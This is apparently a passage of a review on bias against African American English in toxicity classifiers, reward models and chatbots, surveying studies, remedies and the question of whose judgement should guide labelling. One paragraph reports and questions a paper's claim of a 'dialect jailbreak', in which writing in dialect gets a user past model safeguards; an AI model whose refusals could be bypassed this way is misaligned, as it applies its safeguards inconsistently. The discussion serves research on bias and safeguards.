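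Sun and colleagues examined the internal states of the smaller Llama 3 8B and found that the chatbot version tended to treat "black" in the indirect test as a colour. When they inserted the internal state from a prompt clearly about race, the rate of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. On their account, the chatbot suppresses stereotypes only when it represents the topic as race.

This could explain why a model that is polite about Black people is harsh about AAE, since a tweet in AAE need not mention race. But the study didn't test dialect, and its most striking number is hard to interpret. If the chatbot takes "black" to mean a colour, pairing it with a revolver may reflect the colour of revolvers more than racism. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the rate was almost the same, at 93.6%. With names typical of Black and white Americans, which are hard to mistake for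 colours, the chatbot gave the Black name the bad word only 38.5% of the time.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to complete sentences on sensitive topics. Some requests began with a short profile ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and others had no profile but were in AAE or another dialect. Gemma 3 refused or sidestepped much more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the request was in AAE. Qwen 3 never refused.

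The paper calls this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets a user past a model's safeguards, but its own counts suggest that the difference probably came from leaving out the profile rather than from adding the dialect. Gemma 3 sidestepped the AAE request slightly more often than a plain SAE request with no profile. Most of the supposed refusals were also replies such as requests for the full prompt. The models' completions were somewhat more negative in tone after AAE requests. However, the researchers tested only one AAE sentence, which they wrote with a language model's help, so the tone could be a response to its "Yo" as much as to AAE.

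## Which remedies have been tried, and how well do they work?

Most remedies tested on African American English (AAE) apply to toxicity classifiers, where researchers first noticed the problem, or to finished language models. Methods for repairing reward models come from work on other biases, such as a preference for long answers, and developers would have to adapt them to dialect.

### Hiding dialect from a toxicity classifier

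Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to build a classifier that couldn't tell which tweets were in AAE. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier predicts toxicity from them. A third part, the adversary, tries to predict from the same numbers whether the tweet is in AAE. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the other two parts to minimise

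$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\text{toxicity prediction},\,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{dialect prediction},\,0.5)$$

Here *y* is the workers' label and each 𝓛 is a measure of error. The second term is smallest when the adversary can only predict "50%". The researchers set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding dialect.

With the Founta data, the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier marked as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. With the Davidson data, that share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Workers had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that dataset toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones in the test set, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. Xia and colleagues attribute it to this shortage of harmless AAE tweets. But the Davidson-trained classifier also did slightly worse on 20,000 other AAE tweets, so the small test set can't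 be the whole explanation. When nearly every AAE tweet has a toxic label, a model can hardly learn to ignore dialect and still detect toxicity, because the two are almost the same signal.

Even at its best, the method hid dialect only partly. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points, and with longer training, the classifier's own accuracy dropped sharply.

### Filtering the data or correcting the labels

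In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several remedies on the Founta data. One trains the classifier together with a second model whose only input is each tweet's estimated dialect. Training combines the two models' predictions, so the classifier gains little by learning the link between dialect and toxicity labels that the second model already captures. The researchers discard the second model after training.

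Two other remedies keep only a third of the data. AFLite removes tweets that very simple classifiers get right, because a shortcut may be enough to classify them. The "hard" filter keeps the tweets whose labels were hardest for the model to learn.

The last remedy changes labels. Researchers used GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in SAE, then relabeled a tweet from toxic to harmless if a classifier rated its SAE version harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

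The last column of the table shows how much more often each classifier flagged tweets by African American users than tweets by white users, all of whom had stated their race.

| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Gap between authors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Partner model | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| AFLite third | 16.8% | 4.3 |
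| Hard third | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Relabelling did best on both measures, though it beat the hard filter by only one point on AAE tweets. The two differ more on the gap between authors, which the hard filter barely reduced. This is likely because a filter can't correct labels. If a worker mistook a friendly tweet for abuse, the filter can drop the tweet, but the classifier still won't learn that it was friendly. Mistaken labels may also be hard to learn, in which case the hard filter would keep many of them.

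The paper therefore supports relabelling over filtering, but Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3's translations to do it in practice, because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE. A translator that softened real insults would also cause abusive tweets to be labelled harmless. Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label instead. Dialect priming is a cheaper way to improve labels. It made Sap and colleagues' workers less likely to call AAE tweets offensive, but it made language models' labels worse.

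### Adding preference pairs that target a bias

For reward models, the closest equivalent to relabelling is to add preference pairs with known answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, but not for dialect.

The first step was to measure each bias. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature being tested, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the reward models disagreed with the majority of judges on 39.4% of pairs.

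Part of the problem was in the training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer was labelled as the preferred one 65.5% of the time. Reward models then exaggerated such patterns. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, keeping the original chosen answer as the winner. After fine-tuning on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, the models' disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1). It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute both rises to overcorrection, since the models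 had not favoured these features more than people did.

A developer who copied this recipe for dialect would probably overcorrect too. The feature always appears in the losing answer, so the model learns that it is bad in itself. For AAE, the aim is for dialect not to matter, which requires pairs of two kinds. Let *q* be the better answer's lead on content and *k*, as before, the model's penalty for AAE. If the better answer is in AAE and the worse one in SAE, the lead shrinks to *q* − *k*. If the dialects are the other way round, it grows to *q* + *k*. With one pair of each kind, the Bradley-Terry training loss is

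$$-\log\sigma(q-k)-\log\sigma(q+k)$$

This loss is lowest at *k* = 0, because it is symmetric in *k* and curves upwards. With only the first kind of pair, the loss keeps falling as *k* becomes more negative, so the model would learn to give AAE a bonus. The pull towards zero is also stronger when the two items in a pair are similar in quality. Near *k* = 0, it is about 11 times as strong when *q* is 1 as when *q* is 4.

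The conversations that Barnhart and colleagues translated into AAE contain no such mixed pairs. Developers who created mixed pairs by translation would need AAE speakers to check them, because a clumsy translation could make the better answer the worse one.

### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

Training with a corrected reward model may still produce a bad chatbot. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot using a reward model and a penalty for long answers. At the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy both stayed at their original levels in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused these changes.

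A reward model's biases overlap. Hedging makes text longer, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score confident text higher.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of texts can reliably detect this, because training moves a chatbot towards answers that the test set may not contain. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, but a different chatbot at the start of training. In the first case, the correction works cleanly. In the second, it works but strengthens another bias. In the third, it strengthens that other bias without improving the chatbot, and in the fourth, it overcorrects. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out the three worse outcomes.

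An average can also hide a remaining bias. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that had reduced the overall correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. After the correction, the four strongest reward models tended to give shorter answers higher scores among answers to the same prompt, and three of them had a larger length bias than before.

These experiments covered length, confidence and flattery, not dialect, but AAE also tends to occur with other features, often casual spelling and slang in ordinary writing. A reward model could stop penalising a missing *is* but still penalise the features that usually accompany it, so the gap on carefully matched answers would close while the chatbot went on avoiding AAE. A correction that brings the average dialect gap to zero could also leave a penalty for AAE in advice and a bonus for AAE in song lyrics.

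To find out, developers would have to train a chatbot on the corrected reward model, or use it to pick the best of many answers, and then examine the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting chatbots and tracking features that the correction did not target. For dialect, those features should include informality and how AAE speakers rate the answers.

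### Keeping groups of labellers separate

Averaging can erase a minority's preferences even when everyone labels carefully. Suppose 90% of labellers choose an SAE answer over an equivalent AAE one 70% of the time, while the other 10%, who speak AAE, choose the AAE answer 70% of the time. Together they choose the SAE answer 66% of the time, and a single reward model scores it 0.66 points higher. Separate reward models would score it 0.85 points higher for the first group and 0.85 points lower for the second.

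*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) reports the same failure in experiments with majority and minority groups. Its method groups labellers by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the chatbot to do as well as it can for the group it serves worst. In one test with two groups, GPT-4 judged the new chatbot better than its starting model in 57.8% of comparisons for one group and 55.6% for the other.

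Newer methods model individuals. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few basic reward functions *V*₁ to *V*_K and gives each labeller *n* a personal mixture of them:

$$r_n(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\,V_k(x,y)$$

Each person's weights *w* add up to 1. The method then selects some of these personal reward models as a "jury".

*PEBS* (2026) adjusts a shared reward model's scores for each rater, using PRISM, the dataset of 1,500 people described earlier. Before any adjustment, the shared model correctly predicted 64% of the choices of people it had not seen in training. A similar model with a fourteenth of the parameters did only about three points worse, so a bigger model alone doesn't explain much more of people's disagreement. Some of the unexplained disagreement must be noise, but some could be personal taste.

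No published work seems to test these methods on dialect. PRISM would not suit such a test, because it presumably contains few pairs that differ in dialect and doesn't record who speaks AAE. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that group methods typically need stable groups and that membership can be ambiguous or proprietary. Defining the groups by race would be a poor substitute for defining them by dialect.

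*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) needs no group labels because it estimates the size of each group from the choices themselves. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) surveys another family of methods, which give each answer a range of scores instead of one number. Developers could tell from a wide range that labellers disagree about an AAE answer, but not which labellers understood it.

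*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) keeps a single reward model but requires it to match people's choices equally well for every group. This could reduce the accuracy loss that Mire and colleagues found on AAE texts. But the method counts a prediction as correct when it agrees with the human label, so it would not help where labellers wrongly reject AAE answers.

### Steering a finished model towards AAE

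*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports the most developed remedy for AAE itself. The researchers took 17,495 tweets from the collection behind the dialect classifier and had Gemini 3 Flash translate each into SAE and then back into AAE, which left 17,479 sets of three after failed translations were removed. Three AAE speakers checked 2,000 of these sets. All three agreed on whether the SAE version kept the meaning in 91.3% of cases, which measures their agreement, not the share of accurate translations.

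The researchers first had the six audited models label the sentiment of the AAE and SAE versions of each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Gemma 3 gave both versions the same label 85% of the time, but Llama 3.1 70B did so only 47% of the time. Llama often changed its label even between two AAE versions, so the researchers also did a separate analysis of tweets where those two labels matched and AAE speakers had found the back-translation natural. The label still changed with dialect for 13% to 48% of these tweets, depending on the model. The researchers did not test paraphrases in SAE, which might also have changed some labels.

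The translations may also have changed the tone. The researchers checked the corpus with a separate sentiment classifier, which labeled 4,440 of the SAE versions positive but only 3,392 of the AAE originals. Either the translator made tweets more cheerful or the classifier missed positive feeling in AAE, as Dorn and colleagues found for expressions of joy.

For the second part of the audit, the researchers split tweets in two and measured how probable each model found an AAE or SAE ending. Their main bias score takes SAE's lead after an SAE opening and subtracts AAE's lead after an AAE opening, both in log-probability. Write *g* for SAE's general advantage and *m* for the bonus an ending gets for matching the opening. The score is then

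$$(g+m)-(m-g)=2g$$

The score used in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measures how much less predictable African American English (AAE) is overall. The paper interprets a score near zero as a sign that a model matches the user's dialect, but the score can't show this because any bonus for matching cancels out. In all six models, the score was highest for sentences with multiple negatives, such as "ain't nobody".

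The remedy, activation steering, changes a model's internal state while it writes and leaves its weights alone.

1. The researchers fed 7,000 matched AAE and SAE openings to the model and recorded its internal state at each layer, the successive stages of processing. Subtracting the SAE state from the AAE state and averaging gave a "dialect direction" for each layer.
2. To find the layers that matter, they scrambled the AAE words in 1,200 other sentences, then restored the original state at one layer at a time. They kept the four layers where this did most to bring back the preference for an AAE ending.
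3. As the model writes, they add the dialect direction to its state at those four layers:

$$h'_l=h_l+\beta\,w_l\,\hat v_l$$

Here *h* is the state at layer *l*, *v̂* is the direction, *w* gives more weight to the more important layers, and β sets the overall strength. The researchers chose β on 1,000 pairs and tested the result on 2,000 others.

The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening. The fine-tuned versions have a small set of added weights, trained on endings in the same dialect as the opening.

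| Model | Original | Prompt with examples | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering beat both alternatives on every model. A prompt without examples did worst, raising the rate by only 2 to 6 points. But its instruction to judge by meaning and not by "dialect-specific wording" is strange for a test of whether models match the user's dialect.

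The multiple-choice results also depend heavily on the set-up. Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63.4% of the time in the audit, but 42.9% of the time in this test before steering. The paper says only that the two tests used different tweets. In the audit, splitting tweets at the midpoint instead of where the meaning shifts raised Phi-4's rate from 40% to 60%, about as much as steering did. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures because every method was tested on the same items.

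Three AAE speakers from the research team also compared steered and ordinary continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which was which. They rated the steered version a better match to the dialect in 73.0% of judgements and the ordinary version a better match in 9.8%. They also found exaggerated AAE less often in the steered text (5.1% compared with 35.2%). They did not compare steering with prompting or fine-tuning.

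Steering had small side effects at the chosen strengths, except that SAE text became 19% harder for Phi-3 to predict. Models still picked the SAE ending after SAE openings almost as often as before, and scores on general knowledge and maths tests moved by at most 2.5 points. Too much steering did real harm, and at full strength Phi-4 picked the SAE ending after SAE openings 68% of the time, down from 89%.

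These experiments only tested steering on continuing tweets, so they don't show whether it improves answers to questions or makes a model's judgments of people who write in AAE more favorable.

### Training models to write in dialect

Steering can only bring out AAE that a model has already learned. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tried to add missing dialect knowledge, though for Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They continued pretraining three models on about 20 million tokens of text from 18 varieties of English. They then fine-tuned the models on answers that a rule-based program had converted into the target dialect, and finally applied preference training.

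For DPO, the chosen answer was the dialect version and the rejected one was the SAE original. Training on these one-sided pairs suits a model meant to write in one dialect, but it would teach a general reward model to favor that dialect. For GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the reward came mostly from a classifier that detected dialect features.

Annotators usually judged the fine-tuned Llama model more dialectal than an ordinary chatbot for two of the three dialects. Excluding ties, they chose it in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. Only two people judged each dialect, and none was a dialect specialist.

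In a direct comparison of preference training methods, GRPO achieved the highest feature scores, but its dialect was the least convincing for all three varieties. One of its Northern British answers, about decisions that "align with me core values", put a dialect pronoun into corporate prose. A reward model that only counted AAE features would probably encourage the same kind of writing.

Continued pretraining also lowered one Qwen model's score on a set of reasoning tasks from 70.0 to 55.9, though the score recovered after preference training. None of the models had trained specifically for language tasks converted into AAE. On these tasks, the version trained on all varieties gained about 10 points with Qwen and lost about 9 with Gemma after ordinary fine-tuning, so exposure to many kinds of English doesn't reliably help with AAE.

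In *DialectLLM* (2026), Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues questioned whether a model should use every dialect feature that its users do. They asked native speakers, linguists where possible, to judge which features in a standard catalogue of English dialect grammar a chatbot should use. For some dialects, these experts thought it should avoid up to 90% of the features. Other native speakers then compared pairs of replies. They preferred the more restrained reply in 81% of pairs and the one written as a user might write in 4%.

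Fine-tuning on the resulting conversations raised a Qwen model's accuracy at identifying dialects in real texts from 38.9% to 58.3%. But Oh and colleagues define dialects by country and treat SAE as the American dialect, so a model trained on their data would learn to answer AAE speakers in SAE. Their two lists of features would still be useful for AAE. Mire and colleagues tested reward models on answers full of AAE grammar, and AAE speakers might not want such answers either.

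### Which remedies correct biased labels?

Only relabelling changes a biased label. The other methods leave it in the data and limit its influence in different ways.

| Remedy | What it changes | What becomes of a biased label |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, ideally by AAE speakers | The labels | Replaced where someone finds the error |
| Separate reward models for groups | How labels combine | Kept, but no longer outvotes AAE speakers |
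| Balanced mixed-dialect pairs | The training data | Kept, but new pairs count against it |
| Filtering | Which examples remain | Kept unless the filter drops the example |
| Adversarial training | What the model can detect | Kept, but harder for the model to reproduce |
| Training on dialect text | What the model knows | Kept |
| Activation steering | The model's state as it writes | Kept |

Steering is the clearest example of a remedy that masks bias without removing it. The original behaviour returns if a developer switches steering off, and further preference training on the same labels could counteract it. Kondapally and colleagues tried counterfactual fairness fine-tuning on a model judge. This changes the model's weights but, like steering, doesn't correct earlier labels, so a reward model trained on the judge's old labels would still learn to repeat its mistakes.

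A masking remedy may still be the right one if labels aren't the main cause of the dialect penalty. Correcting the labels on all-SAE pairs can't remove a penalty inherited from pretraining. Balanced mixed-dialect pairs could reduce the penalty whatever its source, but nobody has published a test of them on a reward model.

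## Whose judgement should decide how a model treats dialect?

Balanced mixed-dialect pairs would teach a reward model to ignore dialect. Whether it should ignore dialect depends on what people want from a chatbot. Someone who objects to the way a model treats AAE may want it to understand AAE as well as SAE, to judge people who write in AAE no more harshly than others, or to answer them in AAE.

### Three demands

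Few people would argue against the first two demands. Someone who asks in AAE how much of a medicine is safe needs the same answer as anyone else, and a model that screens job applications shouldn't rate a candidate lower for writing "she be working". But companies have not always accepted the first demand. Blodgett and colleagues recount that an Apple employee working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English asked about AAE, and his boss replied that Apple products were "for the premium market".

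Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 can understand an AAE tweet perfectly well and still attach unfavourable adjectives to its author. Blodgett and colleagues argue that AAE cannot be separated from its speakers, so errors in toxicity detection don't just reduce accuracy but also repeat an old injustice towards those speakers.

The third demand is the disputed one, and a model could fail it while meeting the other two. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes systems that translate a user's AAE into SAE before the main model reads it. If the translation is good, the main model understands the question and can't treat the user worse for their dialect. The paper objects that this erases the dialect. That hardly matters for a question about tax, but it matters a great deal when users want help with their own writing. Given the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five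 of the paper's six models preferred to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". A writing assistant with that preference would switch the writer from AAE to SAE in the middle of a sentence.

In audits of reward models, a model that is less accurate on AAE texts fails to meet the first demand. A lower score for an AAE answer than for the same answer in SAE concerns only the third demand, because an SAE answer can be both correct and respectful. Finding out whether that gap harms AAE speakers requires asking them how they want a chatbot to answer.

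### What AAE speakers say about chatbots that use AAE

Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, had three language models rewrite the chatbot's side of 100 ten-turn conversations in light, medium or heavy AAE. The conversations were set in places such as shops, clinics and classrooms. The raters were university students who had grown up with AAE and still used it often. Twelve of them rated the written conversations on 5-point scales.

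They gave the SAE version the best scores on every measure, by especially wide margins for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role. Light and medium AAE were rated about as inoffensive as SAE, but heavy AAE scored worst on almost every measure. The heavy versions had more than three respellings per turn to imitate pronunciation, which the researchers suspect made the chatbot sound like a caricature.

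The results were different when eight raters heard the conversations in a synthetic voice. The best version combined an African American voice with SAE wording and scored higher than the standard voice on every measure. Light AAE in the same voice also scored higher than the standard chatbot on warmth, similarity to the rater and willingness to use it. With so few raters, all from one university, the exact rankings could easily change in a larger study.

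*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 498 Black Americans who used AAE. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An AAE chatbot offered suggestions for one video, and an SAE chatbot for the other. Each time, participants could accept the suggestion or work out the answer themselves. Each suggestion showed only an opening phrase and hid the answer, so participants could judge it only by its wording.

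Participants accepted the SAE chatbot's suggestions slightly more often than the AAE chatbot's (effect size 0.12). They also trusted it more (0.19), found it more satisfying (0.20) and less frustrating (0.21), and preferred it when asked to choose (0.44). The two chatbots did not differ in how much they felt like a social presence. These figures leave out participants who didn't recognise the AAE chatbot's dialect. The paper's breakdown by gender implies that 399 remained.

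The comments were more divided than the averages suggest. The researchers tagged 44 comments about the AAE chatbot as "resonates", and one participant said, "It just sounds more fun to interact with". Others called it unnatural or disrespectful, or said it sounded like someone who didn't know "how to speak proper English".

### Is a reward for SAE answers a harm?

These results suggest that many AAE speakers would agree with a reward model that scores the SAE answer to an ordinary factual question higher. Native speakers of other English dialects also mostly chose the reply with less dialect when Oh and colleagues showed them pairs. So a scoring gap in favour of SAE is not always harmful.

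Penalizing AAE does harm when the task calls for it. Dialogue for a barber in a novel, a text to a cousin or a half-finished tweet would all sound wrong in SAE. A reward model that subtracts the same amount from every AAE answer's score could be right about the clinic and wrong about the barber. The model takes the prompt as input, so in principle it could learn the difference, but only if its training pairs include both kinds of request.

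People who call for AAE answers probably want a chatbot to reply in AAE when the user writes in AAE, but neither experiment tested this. Basoah and colleagues asked all their questions in SAE. Finch and colleagues rewrote only the chatbot's turns in AAE and left the user's turns unchanged. A person who replied to SAE in thick dialect would sound odd too. The AAE in both experiments was also machine-generated, so some of the dislike may be dislike of bad AAE.

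Preferring to read SAE is also different from wanting to write it. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found that AAE speakers often have to do the unseen work of adapting their speech in advance so that language technology understands them. Answering in SAE doesn't spare them this work if the model misreads their AAE questions. The two experiments don't weaken the first demand.

A preference that may come from stigma is harder to weigh. The participant who heard AAE as improper English was repeating a view that linguists reject and many schools teach. Finch and colleagues suggest that people expect SAE from computers because they have rarely encountered anything else, and that their preferences might change with exposure. Training on today's preferences would help keep that expectation in place, but a developer who overrides them is telling AAE speakers that they are wrong about what they like,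 which seems worse, at least as a default. An SAE default that any user can easily change fits the present evidence best.

### Appropriation and stereotypes

Basoah and colleagues suggest that some participants disliked the AAE chatbot because they saw its use of the dialect as appropriation. People use a dialect partly to identify with the group that speaks it. A language model doesn't belong to any group, so on this view making its AAE more fluent wouldn't remove the objection. One participant especially disliked the idea if the programmer "isn't Black".

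This objection is strongest when a chatbot guesses from a few words that the user is Black and adopts AAE unasked. It is weaker when an AAE speaker asks for help with a message in AAE, because the voice is then the user's. A defender of AAE chatbots could add that SAE is some people's dialect too, and that a model that writes only SAE is not neutral. Basoah and colleagues themselves say that the SAE "standard" reflects a particular region and a white, male default. That is a good argument against treating SAE as the absence of dialect, but it doesn't show that a chatbot should imitate AAE.

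The stereotyping objection is about the quality of models' AAE. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) notes earlier findings that it often contains grammatical errors and reinforces harmful stereotypes. When Finch and colleagues asked their models to write like a middle-aged African American woman, raters remarked that most of the models sounded like a young man. This is to be expected, given how much of the AAE in pretraining data comes from lyrics and imitations.

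Better data could answer the stereotyping objection but not the appropriation one, and some people might find a flawless imitation more troubling than a clumsy one. Quality may already be less of a problem than the comments above imply. In another recent experiment, Black Americans judged model-written AAE to be as authentic as transcribed interviews with Black Americans and did not find it mocking or offensive. People seem to want control. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites Sandoval and colleagues (2025) as finding that Black users want to choose when a model uses AAE, and other research as finding that unrequested corrections of their AAE are hurtful.

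### What is a labeller for?

Suppose a labeller sees two equally good answers and rejects the one in AAE. Whether this is a mistake depends on why the developer asked for the labeller's judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs a labeller might be doing, and each calls for a different response from the developer.

Labellers may be there to apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". If the designers don't want AAE penalised, a labeller who penalises it is misrepresenting their judgement. They can overrule the label, write a clearer instruction, add worked examples and stop using people who keep getting it wrong. These fixes are inexpensive, but they don't help if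 the designers themselves think AAE is bad English, because a labeller who shares their prejudice represents their judgement accurately and will pass every check.

Alternatively, labellers supply evidence about something the designers don't know. Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 work this way, because the company mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The meaning of an AAE message is a matter of fact, and a labeller who mistakes a joke for a threat gives unreliable evidence about it. The remedy is to recruit AAE speakers. Adding more labellers who misread AAE can make matters worse, because a majority vote becomes more accurate with more voters only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

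| Chance that one labeller reads the message correctly | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

These figures hold only if labellers make their errors independently. If they all learned the same wrong meaning for a phrase, extra votes help even less.

Labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks, and an accurate label of this kind can still mislead. Suppose labellers are asked whether most Americans find a sentence in AAE unprofessional. Someone who answers "yes" may well be right, and the label is then good evidence of a common prejudice. The developer's mistake was to ask about most Americans when the chatbot's answer was meant for someone else. Sampling the people who will use the chatbot would help, but training labellers to report a kinder opinion than the one they hold would make the labels less accurate.

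On Coyne's third model, labellers have authority. They act as a small legislature, and their choice gives the developer a reason to comply whether or not it is correct. A labeller's vote against AAE answers counts as much as anyone else's, and nobody may discard it because it is unwelcome. But Coyne says such authority requires a random or representative group and a developer who has agreed to be bound by the group's decision. The few dozen workers who did most of the early labelling for chatbots were neither random nor representative, so a developer cannot defend their dislike of AAE as the public's decision. A vote on harmfulness also has to express a reasonable view of what is harmful, and it is hardly reasonable to consider an answer harmful because it is in AAE.

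The table adapts Coyne's recommendations to dialect.

| The labeller's job | A question that fits it | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Which answer best fits our policy on dialect? | People who apply the policy reliably | Compare with the designers' labels |
| Give evidence about facts | Which answer responds to what this message means? | AAE speakers | See whether labellers agree |
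| Give evidence about preferences | Which answer would the writer of this message want? | A sample of such users | Don't penalise disagreement |
| Exercise authority | Should the chatbot be able to answer like this? | A random sample of the public | Don't penalise disagreement |

Real instructions often don't make clear whose judgement labellers should apply. InstructGPT's labellers had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could not tell whose idea of these words to use. Given an AAE answer, one labeller might judge it as a customer service reply, another might go by personal taste, and a third might guess what the user wanted. The reward model would then learn a mixture of these standards that matches nobody's view.

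Coyne also considers it inconsistent that OpenAI chose labellers for agreeing with its researchers but also asked them which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. This seems too harsh. Coyne allows that designers may want their model to follow a community's standards, and should then pick people who know those standards. A company that wants AAE speakers treated fairly, and knows that its own staff can't judge AAE, would therefore have good reason to ask labellers which groups' speech they can recognise. It would be inconsistent only if it then rejected those labellers for disagreeing with its staff.

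Coyne recommends dividing labelling into separate questions, each with its own procedure. Factual accuracy calls for evidence, and so does offensiveness, because it depends on what a community thinks. Style is mainly for the company to decide, since it has some right to choose how its product talks. Under this scheme, AAE speakers would judge what an AAE message means, and the community that uses "his ass" would judge whether it is offensive.

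It is harder to say who should choose the default dialect of a model's answers. If dialect is a matter of style, like an excited or a neutral tone, the company can choose SAE without consulting anyone. But by Blodgett and colleagues' argument, AAE belongs to a group of people, which a tone doesn't. A company can reasonably choose SAE for its own chatbot's voice, but it has a much weaker claim to decide that a user's draft in AAE needs correcting, or to teach a reward model that AAE is worse writing.

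### When a minority of labellers disagrees

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* puts the number of AAE speakers at over 30 million, about 9% of the US population. A representative panel of 100 Americans would therefore include about nine. Suppose a panel of 100 with ten AAE speakers compares two replies to a joking message in AAE, one that plays along and one that urges the user to calm down and seek help. In this example, 54 of the 90 people who don't speak AAE choose the cautious reply, but only one of the ten AAE speakers does.

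| Rule for combining the choices | Share for the cautious reply | Its lead in reward score |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's choice becomes the label | 100% | Grows as long as training runs |
| Every person counts equally | 55% | +0.20 |
| The two groups count equally | 35% | −0.62 |
| Only AAE speakers count | 10% | −2.20 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry formula. Majority voting removes the disagreement altogether, and the reward model never learns that nine of the ten people who understood the message best chose the other reply. Keeping the percentages preserves a trace of their view, but only a trace: without the AAE speakers, the share would have been 60% instead of 55%. If *w* is the weight given to AAE speakers, the cautious reply's share is

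$$0.6\,(1-w)+0.1\,w=0.6-0.5\,w$$

which falls below one half only when *w* is above 20%, more than twice their share of the population.

Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for the neglect of a minority's preferences where they ought to count, and blames it partly on developers who treat disagreement as noise. Treating disagreement as noise is reasonable if every labeller is trying to copy the designers, but it is a serious error here, because the disagreement shows who understood the joke. The question is what the message means, so the last row of the table is the best one to train on, and fairness between groups is barely relevant.

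For a question of taste, extra weight is harder to justify and might not have the expected effect. If the panel were choosing between an AAE and an SAE answer to a factual question, the results from Basoah and colleagues suggest that many of the ten AAE speakers would choose SAE. Giving the AAE speakers more weight could then strengthen the reward for SAE, and would override those who enjoyed the AAE chatbot. Group-aware reward models have the same problem within each group. Letting users say which dialect they want avoids imposing one group's preference on everyone.

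### The rules that developers write

If labellers extend the designers' judgement, much depends on what the designers have written down. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and revised it in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Instructions often won't address dialect, since most people who write in AAE won't say how they would like the model to reply.

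OpenAI's revised Model Spec drops much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new part, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use conversations and memories to judge what a person wants. A user's dialect is context of this kind, but a model could easily take it as a sign that the user wants a reply in the same dialect, which many of the AAE speakers in the experiments above would not have wanted.

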